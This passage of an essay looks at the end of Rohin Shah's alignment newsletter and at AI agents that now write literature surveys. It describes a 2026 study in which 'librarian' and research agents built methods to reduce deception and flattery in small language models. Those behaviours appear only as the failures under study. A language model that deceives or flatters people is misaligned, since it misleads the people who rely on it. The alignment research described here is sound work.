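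The growth of the laboratories may also have reduced the need for a newsletter, because someone on a large team can ask colleagues what to read. Many alignment researchers had few colleagues in 2019, when Shah estimated that most of the field consisted of 100 to 200 people. Arb Research estimated that in 2025 the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff were working on one approach alone, adjusting models after their initial training. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes company teams whose ordinary job is to make products behave well.

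### Literature surveys by AI systems

AI systems can now do some of the reading. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tasked AI agents with reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. Jan Hendrik Kirchner had earlier led the dataset project that drew on the newsletter's archive.

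Each run began with four "librarian" agents searching the literature. One covered general methods of safety training, another covered methods for the particular failure, a third covered its causes and how researchers measure it, and the last looked for recent work on related subjects. They wrote entries in a shared survey, checking existing entries to avoid duplicates. Each entry gave the main idea, when it would or would not help, the mathematical objective and a recipe detailed enough to follow. Five research agents then used the survey to design and test methods, and could add entries as they worked.

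During a run, a research agent added an entry on changing a model's behaviour without damaging its other abilities. The entry drew on two arXiv papers and a company's research post, and explained why the technique might suit a small model that was losing skills. This is close to a summary followed by an opinion, and its instructions are more detailed than anything Shah normally provided.

Chen and colleagues collected human ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best idea from experienced researchers, after about six hours on average. The agents tested about 150 methods for each failure, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results. That comparison does not show how much the surveys helped, because the agents read the same literature with or without a human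 idea.

The librarians had an easier editorial task than Shah. Chen and colleagues had already chosen the problem and the tests, so an entry was useful if it helped an agent get a better score. Shah was writing for people still deciding which problems mattered, and he had to judge forum arguments that no benchmark could settle. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, he compared AI researchers with new employees and warned of hiring "someone whose work looks good but only because you are bad at evaluating it". People who rely on an AI-written survey without opening the papers take the same risk, though so did most of Shah's subscribers, since few clicked through to the originals.

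These systems came too late to explain why the newsletter stopped in 2022. They may make it unnecessary to rebuild the newsletter in its old form, since a researcher in 2026 can ask for a survey of a narrow topic and get one the same day. But a person has to know that a topic exists before asking about it, and many readers valued the newsletter for showing them work they would not have looked for.

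### Losses with and without evidence

The newsletter and its audio edition both ended with the July 2022 issue, so the archive, which other projects had reused as a database, is of little help with newer work. None of the later publications in the table has combined frequent coverage of both posts and papers with separately marked opinions and a searchable archive. Arb Research comes closest, but readers may wait a year for its next edition.

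The effects on readers are much less certain. The reader who told Shah in 2019 how much they relied on the newsletter was only predicting a loss, and nobody seems to have asked them again after 2022. Apart's staff identified a gap in the autumn of 2022, when they had a new publication to promote. The person who complained in 2023 described a real inconvenience but gave no example of a researcher who missed something important because of it.

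There is even less evidence about academics outside the alignment community. None appears to have complained publicly about losing touch with the forums' ideas. This is only weak evidence that they didn't lose touch, since anyone who had followed those ideas only through Shah's emails would have been unlikely to complain on LessWrong.
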